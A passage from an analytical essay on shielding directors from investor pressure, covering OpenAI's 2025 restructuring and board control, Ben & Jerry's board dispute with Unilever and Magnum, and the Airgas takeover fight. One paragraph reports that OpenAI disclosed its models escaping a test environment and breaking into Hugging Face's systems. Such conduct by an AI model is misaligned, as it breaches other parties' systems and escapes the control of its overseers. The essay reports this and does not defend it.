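In December 2024, a year after the crisis, OpenAI's management proposed turning the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would be a large shareholder but would no longer control it. Fried and Reiter attribute the plan partly to the Japanese investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on a conversion to a corporation with no cap on investors' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, supervise the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The new structure took effect that October.

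The resulting rules protect the nonprofit's power to choose directors much better than they protect any particular director.

### Who can appoint and remove directors

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI Group's directors through a special class of stock, Class N. Under the company's charter, as Fried and Reiter describe it, a single Class N share gives the Foundation a majority of the votes in director elections. The Foundation can also remove a director at any time. The charter lets the other shareholders remove directors by a vote of two-thirds of their combined voting power, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

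Investors cannot easily rewrite these rules. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to create new stock that votes on directors, except for shares used in acquisitions. It also needs that approval to change its charter or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm. An investor who tried to shrink the board, as Crown did at EMAK, would probably need the Foundation's consent.

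The Foundation's board could still give the power away, because the memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock entirely to that board. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. Giving up the stock is not listed by name, but it would probably count as a change of control. The Foundation does not have to notify California when it removes a director or accepts a resignation.

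### Microsoft's veto

According to OpenAI, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. If votes follow ownership, using the removal power would have required two-thirds of the 74 percent held outside the Foundation, or about 49.3 percent of all shares. The employees, former employees and other investors were together about 2.3 points short of that, so they could not have used the power without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft would have needed another 22.3 points, or nearly half of their combined shares.

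Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the restructuring, describes the threshold as two-thirds of all the company's shareholders, with the Foundation's shares counting against removal. On that reading, investors would need 66.7 of their 74 percentage points. Microsoft could block a removal under either version of the threshold.

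The veto depended on a narrow margin, and a later funding round may have ended it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment. Parameter (2026), a financial news site, put the full round at $122 billion and the resulting valuation at $852 billion. If the new shares diluted every earlier holder equally, each kept about 86 percent (730/852) of its previous percentage stake.

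| Percentage of the company | October 2025 | After the 2026 round, if dilution was equal |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26 | 22.3 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 23.1 |
| Other earlier holders | 47 | 40.3 |
| New money | none | 14.3 |
| Needed to remove a director | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Available without Microsoft | 47 | 54.6 |

On these figures Microsoft can no longer block a removal alone, but outvoting it would take about 95 percent of the other shareholders' votes. Amazon held roughly 5 percent by July 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, and could restore the block by voting with Microsoft.

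Microsoft may also have kept its veto. In May 2026 Parameter put Microsoft's stake at 26.79 percent, a figure that may or may not include the new shares. If it does, Microsoft still has more than a third of the votes outside the Foundation, provided the Foundation owns more than about 19.6 percent. All these percentages are on a diluted basis, which typically counts shares that holders have a right to but do not yet own, so the actual votes could differ.

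Fried and Reiter think the removal power has "little bite" in any case, because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with someone of its own choosing. Investors would need a two-thirds majority just to replace one Foundation appointee with another. Not For Private Gain describes a greater risk, that shareholders could use the power to remove individual directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The threat of removal might matter more than an actual vote, because a director who learns that holders of two-thirds of the outside shares want them gone may resign first, and a replacement who has watched this happen may be more careful.

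### Two boards with nearly the same members

At first, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026, David Vélez, chief executive of Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board only. These appointments brought the Foundation's board to 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Investors could therefore remove at most three company directors in 12 months.

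Both attorneys general had required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment met that condition. OpenAI had said that a sitting director would give up a company seat to meet it, but the Foundation added a new director instead, and no existing director gave up a seat. Still, Christiano is a substantial choice. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend. By Toner's account, the board had been deadlocked in 2023 over adding AI safety researchers. Christiano joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings, but cannot vote in them.

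The Foundation's independence has the most practical force in the safety committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, but the chair may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back.

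Kolter is safer from investors than any director on the company's board, because investors' power to remove directors does not extend to the Foundation. He is less safe from his fellow Foundation directors, since the directors choose their own successors and most of them also help run the company whose products he can stop. Delaware's release names him as chair only "initially". The memorandum requires notice to California of material changes to the committee's authority, but not of a change of chair.

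OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the argument has some merit. Two boards with different members could issue conflicting instructions, and a Foundation board that knew little about the business would supervise it badly. But a director who sits on both boards has two sets of duties and must keep track of which applies. The attorneys general's remedy is annual training on those duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers deliver together.

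Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would do little for the mission and would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. Giving an outside body the right to appoint directors entrenches whoever controls that body, and at OpenAI that body, the Foundation, includes the chief executive.

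The directors' business ties make this harder to judge. Not For Private Gain says Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, and it considers a majority of the directors entangled with OpenAI's business in some way. Altman had raised a similar objection to D'Angelo in 2023. The memorandum requires a majority of independent directors on the company's board but lets that board decide who qualifies. A majority could therefore overlook a friendly director's conflict or find one in a critic. A director no longer deemed independent would keep the seat but could not serve on the audit, pay or nominating committees, which the memorandum reserves for independent directors.

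### The pressures of 2023 under the new rules

OpenAI's board in October 2023 would have failed the independence requirement, because three of its six members worked for the company. Altman is now the only manager on either board. An executive could still tell directors that their colleagues want a particular member removed, as Altman allegedly did with Toner, but one departure is much less likely to shift the majority on a board of 11.

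A director today could also give a better answer to the lawyer who told Toner that staying on the board would breach her duties. Fried and Reiter quote a clause in the charter under which a director who puts the mission first on safety and security, as the rules require, commits no breach and has no liability "whatsoever". But the clause might not have protected the directors in 2023, because their stated quarrel with Altman was about trust. A board that dismissed a chief executive for lack of candour would now have to connect the decision to safety to rely on the clause.

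On other matters, Delaware law gives directors wide latitude in balancing profit against the public benefit. It protects a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over the balance, a claim that investors appear to have lacked in 2023. But while the company remains unlisted, only those with at least 2 percent of the shares can sue, and the charter shields directors without a conflict from paying damages. A well-advised director would therefore have little reason to resign over a threat to sue.

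The new rules do nothing about the most damaging threat of 2023, that nearly all the staff would leave. Employees can still resign together, and a rival can still offer to hire them. Employees also have more to lose from a dispute, because their stock no longer has a cap on profits and OpenAI's valuation has risen from about $86 billion at the time of the crisis to $852 billion. In principle, employees who hold voting shares can now join investors in removing a director, which gives staff in a revolt a formal way to act that they lacked before.

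OpenAI has also arranged for computing power from companies other than Microsoft. It has committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, but in February 2026 it also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing capacity from the chipmaker Nvidia. Having several suppliers should make it harder for any one of them to paralyse the company. But all three own shares in OpenAI, so a supplier unhappy with a director could put pressure on the company through its contract and, presumably, its shareholder vote.

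Nothing in the rules deals with leaks, hostile labels or calls to staff. The Foundation's power to refill seats makes a campaign against one company director less rewarding, because the replacement may hold the same views. That depends on a majority of the Foundation's board holding firm, and the overlap between the two boards is a serious weakness. A director who gives in to pressure and leaves both boards weakens both at once. If the boards had different members, opponents would have to wear down one group and then the other, much as a challenger facing a staggered board has to win two elections. At OpenAI, a campaign that drove every director off the company's board would hit everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter and Christiano.

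Fried draws a similar conclusion from the investors' side. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, quotes him as saying that the directors are "not really constrained any more than the directors were constrained in 2023". Fried considers drastic action unlikely in the near term but thinks a structure has to work for decades, including under less congenial successors. Gioino adds that Altman selected the current board. This overstates Altman's influence, since the departing directors insisted that D'Angelo keep his seat.

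### What the attorneys general can do

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Fried and Reiter read the 2025 conditions as allowing the attorneys general to intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission or fails to remove them, or if the safety committee neglects its work. California can take disputes over its memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The state can hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense. Senior company executives must be available to meet the California office every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year.

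These powers protect the mission and would help a director under attack only indirectly. An attorney general could object if the Foundation replaced a safety-minded director with someone hostile to the mission, but none of the conditions lets an attorney general reinstate a director who has resigned. The powers could also take too long to use. Jennings's review of the restructuring took more than a year, and even the notice period for a change of control is 21 days, while the 2023 board gave in after five days.

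Critics also doubt that the attorneys general will use their powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is a counterexample, though it lasted less than a week, and Kolter's evidence about delayed releases is another. Fried doubts the agreement itself. He told Gioino that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the terms if its structure makes it hard to list its shares at a good valuation. Dina reports that a listing could come in 2027. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

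In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that its safety committee would oversee the investigation. After the disclosure, Not For Private Gain published a review in September that rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three of its commitments: putting the mission first on safety, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and keeping a majority of independent directors. The group found no public evidence that the safety committee had any dedicated staff, and it did not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. The rating comes from campaigners working with limited public information, and no court has ruled on it.

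### Larry Summers leaves the board

Lawrence Summers left the board three weeks after the new rules took effect, for unrelated reasons. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and former president of Harvard, had joined in the settlement of November 2023. On 12 November 2025 a US House committee published thousands of documents from the estate of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had pleaded guilty to sex offences in 2008 and died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on further charges. The documents included years of friendly emails between Epstein and Summers, continuing into 2019. In some of them, Summers asked for advice about pursuing a woman.

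Summers did not dispute that the emails were genuine. On 17 November he said he was "deeply ashamed" and would step back from public commitments, and two days later he resigned from OpenAI's board. The board said it respected his decision. Neither statement addressed whether his colleagues had asked him to leave.

The accusation against Summers had a much firmer basis than most of what people said about the OpenAI directors in 2023. Anyone could read what he had written, whereas the disputed remark about Toner reached other directors second-hand. Summers could answer in public because the emails did not concern confidential board business. The committee was investigating Epstein, and there is no sign that anyone published the emails to change a vote at OpenAI. The partisan reasons American politicians had for publicising the emails do not make them less authentic.

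Their relevance to his job is more debatable. The emails revealed no misconduct at OpenAI, and appearing in them is not evidence that Summers took part in Epstein's crimes. But a director of a charity meant to act for all of humanity needs the public's trust, and staying close to a convicted sex offender for a decade is a fair reason to question someone's judgment. Shareholders of an ordinary company could reasonably have questioned it too.

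No one used a removal rule against Summers. Investors did not assemble two-thirds of the outside shares, the Foundation announced no vote to remove him, and the attorneys general had no part in approving his exit. He could have stayed as long as his fellow directors tolerated him. The Foundation could have filled his seat at once, but it announced no new directors until Vélez and Vince joined the following July.

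A rule strong enough to keep Summers in office despite public disgust would have been a bad one, because it would also have protected a director who deserved to go. But the ease of his exit also creates a risk. Someone who wanted to change a safety decision could search a director's old correspondence, publish only the embarrassing parts and wait for a resignation. The published emails could all be genuine, and the Foundation's appointment power would only let it choose the replacement.

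## How Ben & Jerry's protected board was emptied

Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker, answered to no investor. The company's owner had promised to remove one of them only if a majority of them requested it in writing. Six were in office at the start of December 2025. All six were gone by late January 2026, though no majority had asked the owner to remove anyone.

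### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and combined business with political campaigning. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, which attracted buyers, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever signed a merger agreement that left a separate board in charge of the company's principles. Fried and Reiter describe the terms in detail.

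The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one of them with the chief executive, and the other nine belonged to independent directors, whom the agreement calls Class I directors. A majority of these chose new members and the chair. As the sole shareholder, the owner formally elected every director, but it had promised to elect the people the independent directors named. The removal clause appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the Foundation, a charity, filed jointly with the directors. The clause required the owner to remove a director if a majority of that director's class requested it in writing, and provided that the owner "shall not otherwise remove any member of the Company Board". Removing an independent director therefore took five signatures when nine were in office, and four when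 there were six.

The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe standard, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that the step would damage the brand. It also decided where the company's charitable money went, and over 24 years more than $68 million went to the Foundation. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors. Every employee reported to that chief executive, so the board could veto some decisions but could not give employees orders.

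Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the deal differed from others involving socially responsible companies because it was permanent. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said. But the independent directors served one-year terms, so they depended on the owner to keep its promise and re-elect them every year.

### Twenty quiet years and a decision about Israel

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says it talked Unilever out of closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. It released flavours in support of Barack Obama and of action on climate change. The directors considered suing Unilever at times but didn't.

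Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s in Israel and in Israeli-controlled territories beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board about sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, founder of the nonprofit Oakland Institute, joined the board in 2008 and became its chair in 2018. On 19 July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

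The board could not even control the wording of the announcement. The chief executive had someone add a line promising that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had not wanted to make this promise, and they sent NBC a statement disowning it.

More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion. That was less than 1 percent of Unilever's value, then about $150 billion, and the funds were selling to other investors. Still, Unilever reported in March 2025 that at least nine states kept it or Ben & Jerry's on their boycott lists, almost three years after it had reversed the decision.

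Fried and Reiter also cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value in July 2021. Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time, as they acknowledge, and the headline of the article they cite for the fall is about rising commodity prices. The activist investor Nelson Peltz bought shares, urged Unilever to end the boycott and joined its board in July 2022. Alan Jope, the chief executive, announced his retirement two months later, but by then he had also failed to buy a consumer health business from the drugmaker GSK. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever's investors, but nobody can say by how much.

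### The transfer to Zinger and two lawsuits

In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by giving him what he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The independent directors sued Unilever the next month, arguing that it had given away part of a brand that the merger agreement had placed in their care.

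Unilever and the board settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or helping them directly. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, which Fried and Reiter describe as two organisations that support boycotting Israel, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable.

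The directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had refused further donations, failed to pay for the farmers, blocked four statements about Gaza, and threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members individually. In later versions of the complaint, they accused Unilever of blocking a post about Donald Trump's inauguration and of forcing out Dave Stever, the chief executive, because he cooperated with the board. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, the executive Peter ter Kulve told Stever to fix his board and added, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

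### The audit of the Foundation

In April 2025 Unilever demanded an audit of the Foundation, which was receiving about $5 million a year, and reportedly threatened to stop the payments if the Foundation did not agree. Unilever cut off the money in June, saying that the trustees "have continued to resist basic oversight".

The two sides disagree even about what the audit found. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that the audit found conflicts of interest and a lack of governance and financial control. The Foundation says in its brief that the audit found no wrongdoing, but also that Unilever has never handed over the audit report, so it is unclear how the Foundation can be so sure. According to the brief, Unilever had not asked for an audit in 24 years and did so only after the directors had expanded their lawsuit. The timing is suspicious,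 but Unilever also had a good reason to want an audit, because it had given away $68 million without one.

The Foundation had to leave its office in July 2026. It announced that it would suspend operations on 31 December unless a court ruled in its favour, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026) reports that the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had created to take over its ice cream brands, replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the Foundation. Both statements may be true, because the Foundation says Magnum would pay only if the trustees accepted term limits and restrictions on criticising Magnum. The Foundation also alleges that Unilever threatened its future funding unless Mittal stepped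 down as a trustee. If so, Unilever was using the charity's funding to pressure the chair of the board.

### The charges against Mittal, and her reply

Magnum made a detailed case against Mittal in a court filing of 4 September 2026, nearly nine months after she lost her seat. The company called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" and alleged that she used a racial and sexist insult about a former director, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Magnum also accused her of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates and of channelling about $350,000 from the Foundation to the Oakland Institute.

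Mittal's lawyer responded that Magnum was trying to "intimidate, threaten, and character assassinate" her because Peltz was displeased that she speaks up for Palestinian rights. The lawyer added that Unilever executives had once denounced the same allegations as slander. Peltz's fund, which owns about 3.7 percent of Magnum, declined to comment.

Mittal had already sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into resigning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief describes an offer from Unilever's general counsel. Unilever would give Mittal a prominent position in a nonprofit that it would fund with millions of dollars if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit, but would publicise the allegations if she refused. Such an offer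 would be a pressure campaign, but no court has found that Unilever made it. Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss her defamation suit.

No court has ruled on Magnum's accusations either. The one about the grants deserves the most attention, because a trustee whose charity funds her own organisation has a conflict of interest whatever her politics. Mittal became a trustee of the Foundation in 2012, and in 2021 a watchdog group complained to the US tax authorities about a payment of $104,000 to the institute. Such grants can be proper if the other trustees know about the connection and decide without her. Her lawyer's reply to the press addresses Magnum's motives but does not explain the money. The directors allege that Unilever gave the investigation of Mittal to a law firm that had helped to organise the audit, which would mean the investigation was not independent.

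### Six seats in six weeks

Magnum did not have to prove any of this to end Mittal's time on the board. It separated from Unilever on 6 December 2025, with Unilever keeping 19.9 percent of the shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum rewrote the bylaws within ten days of the separation, although the directors say it had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

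The new bylaws limited directors to nine years, including years already served. Three of the six independent directors were over the limit. Mittal, who had served for about 17 years, lost her seat at once. Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson could stay until the end of the year.

The directors also had to sign Magnum's code of conduct. Ben & Jerry's described this as "reaffirming" an existing requirement, and Unilever's code had applied to them before. The directors say Magnum's code would have given the company control over their personal phones and social media devices. The three who were still eligible resigned instead of signing.

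Magnum also blocked a new appointment. The independent directors had chosen Chris Miller, who had worked for Ben & Jerry's for 17 years and run its social mission. By their account, ter Kulve, now Magnum's chief executive, welcomed him the same day and called the appointment "excellent news". Days later Magnum rejected him under bylaws it had adopted after his appointment.

| Date | Event | Independent directors left |
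|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2025 | Magnum separates from Unilever | 6 |
| By 15 December | The term limit ends Mittal's directorship | 5 |
| By 31 December | The term limit ends Henderson's and Dodson's | 3 |
| By 23 January 2026 | The other three resign over the code | 0 |

Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that two directors remained, both with links to Magnum or Unilever.

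A self-perpetuating board needs at least one remaining member to appoint the others. If one of the last three directors had stayed, that director could have claimed the right to do this. Once all three had gone, Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would then choose the rest. The directors who resigned over the code may therefore have given up the board's claim to choose its own members, as well as their seats. Signing the code was also risky, because it might have looked like acceptance of the new rules. Magnum now argues in court that the directors gave up their right to challenge the 2025 bylaws. The directors reply in their brief that accepting an earlier set in 2022 could not have waived that right.

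Jochanan Senf, who replaced Stever as chief executive, told The Shelby Report (2025) that the changes were "strengthening governance, increasing transparency". Cohen called them a "blatant power grab", FoodBev reported. A nine-year limit has some precedent, since Britain's corporate governance code treats longer service as a reason to question whether a director is still independent. But if Magnum had only wanted new directors, it could have started counting in December 2025 or let the independent directors pick the replacements. Instead it counted past service and rejected the one person they had picked.

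### Disqualified or removed?

The legal dispute is over whether making directors ineligible amounts to removing them. Magnum maintains that it amended the bylaws properly and that the amendments codified existing requirements. The merger agreement does bar the election of an "Ineligible Director", a term it defines. The directors reply that the agreement sets no maximum length of service, and that an owner cannot use a bylaw to escape a promise it made in a contract. They cite an 1879 New York decision.

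The directors have the stronger argument in one respect, because an owner's promise not to remove them is worth very little if it can disqualify them instead. Delaware judges have been wary of similar manoeuvres. In *Kurz*, Laster reasoned that a bylaw cannot disqualify a director in mid-term, and another court struck down a bylaw that shortened directors' terms at Airgas, an industrial gas company. But those rulings do not bind a court deciding a case about a Vermont company. The one-year terms also help Magnum, which can say, at least of Henderson and Dodson, that it only declined to re-elect them.

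On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the directors nor the Foundation a right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, including over the appointment and removal of directors. He acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*), but read the agreement's list of the board's powers as complete.

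The directors had reasonably warned that this reading would make their rights depend on Unilever's willingness to police itself. If the owner breaks a promise to the company and the directors cannot sue on the company's behalf, managers appointed by the owner decide whether to sue. Just Food reported that Magnum welcomed the ruling and said Ben & Jerry's was "thriving" under its ownership.

Castel left the directors free to challenge the new eligibility rules, and two claims about missed payments survive in full. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. The suit was still under way on 1 December 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026). So a year after Magnum imposed the term limit, there was still no reported decision on whether it was lawful. The Foundation expects its own challenge to run into 2027 and plans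 to have suspended its work by then.

### Who sits on the board now

Five days after Castel's ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Nora Benavidez is a civil rights lawyer at the advocacy group Free Press. Michael McAfee runs PolicyLink, which works on economic equity, and Eva Schulte runs Friends of the San Juans, an environmental group. According to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*, they hold Class I seats and the company found them through an executive search. If the two directors who remained in January are still there, the board has five members and six empty seats.

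Cohen says the company appointed the three directors improperly. Under the 2000 terms, independent directors choose their own successors, and none were in office to do so. A company spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The company also signalled that it intended to replace the Foundation entirely.

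An owner that wanted silence would be unlikely to pick a free speech lawyer like Senf, who still comments publicly on American democracy and the midterm elections. But the new directors know what happened to the last people who defied the owner, and that may deter them from doing the same.

Customers do not seem to have punished Magnum. Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025 after 47 years, and Cohen has campaigned against the owner since, but Magnum reports that sales of Ben & Jerry's grew by more than 9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, Altman's supporters could threaten to take almost the whole staff with them. The Ben & Jerry's directors had the support of two famous founders, but none of their supporters could threaten Magnum with comparable damage.

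### Fried and Reiter's warning

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. Investors can replace ordinary directors, and can pay them in shares so that they gain when the company does. Neither method works on guardians, because investors cannot dismiss them and nobody can measure their goal of benefiting society well enough to reward progress towards it.

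At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the territories, but Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, ended up owning the local business permanently. At OpenAI, dismissing Altman put investors' money at risk, and after his return prominent safety-minded researchers left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose such guardians again unless investors can dismiss them, as they can at Anthropic. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, since competitors would quickly take any profitable opportunity the guardians refused.

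Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a related, confidential arbitration, but he does not identify the dispute or the side that called him. This matters where the paper characterises people's motives, as when it calls Mittal the "anti-Israel Board chair".

Two failures are not much evidence for a general rule, and they involved very different boards. OpenAI's directors controlled the entire business, while those at Ben & Jerry's could do little more than block decisions. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement also lasted for two decades without an open fight. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians might work well for a long time, even indefinitely, but they argue that investors cannot know who will hold the seats later. The quiet years may also have depended on the directors choosing disputes that Unilever could lose without much harm. Keeping one factory open costs a multinational far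 less than a dispute that sets state governments against it.

The claim that the directors defeated their own mission is harder to assess, because Unilever transferred the business to Zinger over their objections. Still, directors who care about results have to consider how the owner will respond, and these directors could not in practice stop the sale. Fried and Reiter suggest that they either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The directors could point to some gains. Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, and Unilever promised $20 million over ten years for Palestinian farmers, though the directors say it has not paid as agreed.

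Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which they say was about sustainability, nonprofits, philanthropy and food ingredients. Yet the mission statement they quote in a footnote commits the company to eliminating "injustices in our local, national and international communities". The statement also describes the mission as "nonpartisan", which supports their argument. But a flavour celebrating Obama was not obviously nonpartisan either, and it caused no public break with Unilever.

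The OpenAI half of the argument depends on a guess about what would have happened if the board had left Altman alone. Fried told Gioino that he was not saying the directors "did the wrong thing", only that the result was the opposite of what they wanted. He may be right that safety suffered, but people leave companies for many reasons, and one of the safety-minded researchers whose departure he and Reiter cite, Murati, had pressed the board to bring Altman back.

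Fried and Reiter classify the Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated from investors, but a ruling on the bylaws could change that. In a footnote, they consider the objection that the directors were accountable after all, since Magnum forced several of them out. They reply that the legality of the move is in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if nobody could remove the directors. If the court upholds the term limit, Unilever could probably have used one against Mittal in 2021, and OpenAI would be the only real example of full insulation. If the court strikes it down, the agreement did protect the directors, but Magnum will have run the company without them for at least a year.

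## How staggered terms and a 67% threshold held at Airgas

Airgas, an American distributor of industrial gases, had written its directors' protection into its charter, whereas the Ben & Jerry's directors had relied on their owner's promise. Air Products, a larger company, spent a year in 2010 and 2011 publicly trying to get past that protection. Shareholders voted out three Airgas directors and passed a bylaw to bring the next election forward by months, but the board kept control.

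### The bid and the charter

Chandler (2011), the judge who heard the case, gives the fullest account of the contest in *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. In October 2009 John McGlade, the chief executive of Air Products, privately offered to buy Airgas for $60 a share in stock. He made the offer to Peter McCausland, who had founded Airgas and still ran it, and the Airgas board refused. In February 2010 Air Products offered shareholders $60 a share in cash directly, and over the next ten months it raised the price to $63.50, $65.50 and finally $70. The directors rejected every offer as too low.

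Air Products could not simply buy the shares, because Airgas had a poison pill that would heavily dilute the stake of anyone who bought more than 15 percent of the company's shares without the board's approval. Unless a court intervened, only the board could lift the pill, so Air Products needed a board willing to do so.

Airgas had nine directors in three classes, and all except McCausland were independent. As in the earlier nine-seat example, a challenger had to win two annual elections to gain a majority. Under the charter, shareholders also needed the votes of 67 percent of all outstanding shares to remove a director without cause before the term ended, or to adopt any bylaw inconsistent with the existing bylaws on directors and their terms.

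The removal threshold made Airgas's directors easier to remove than Delaware's default rule would have, because shareholders did not need to show cause if holders of 67% of the shares agreed. Holders of a third of the shares could call a special meeting to vote on removal. Airgas's lawyers counted 85 Delaware companies in the Fortune 500 with staggered boards, and only six of them allowed removal without cause between annual meetings.

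### A vote to hold the next election early

Air Products nominated three candidates for the 2010 annual meeting. It also proposed a bylaw that would move the next annual meeting to 18 January 2011, four months after the 2010 meeting, and put every later one in January. If its candidates won at both meetings, it would have a majority of the board by the end of January 2011.

Airgas's board had already delayed that year's annual meeting. The bylaws had required it to be held by the end of August, but in April 2010 the board gave itself the power to choose any date, and it chose 15 September. One director testified that the delay gave the company more time to inform shareholders and to show better results.

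The adviser ISS recommended voting for the three candidates and against the January bylaw. It thought an early meeting would weaken the board's position in negotiating a higher price. Airgas countered by offering shareholders a special meeting on 21 June 2011, at which they could elect most of the board, if the bylaw failed to win a majority.

All three candidates won, and the bylaw passed narrowly. Chandler (2010) gives the vote counts in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, his earlier ruling on the bylaw.

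| | Millions of shares | Percentage of all shares |
|---|---|---|
| For each Air Products candidate | 46.7 | 55.8 |
| For McCausland, the most popular of the losing directors | 26.5 | 31.7 |
| For the January bylaw | 38.3 | 45.8 |
| Needed to remove a director without cause | 56.0 | 67.0 |

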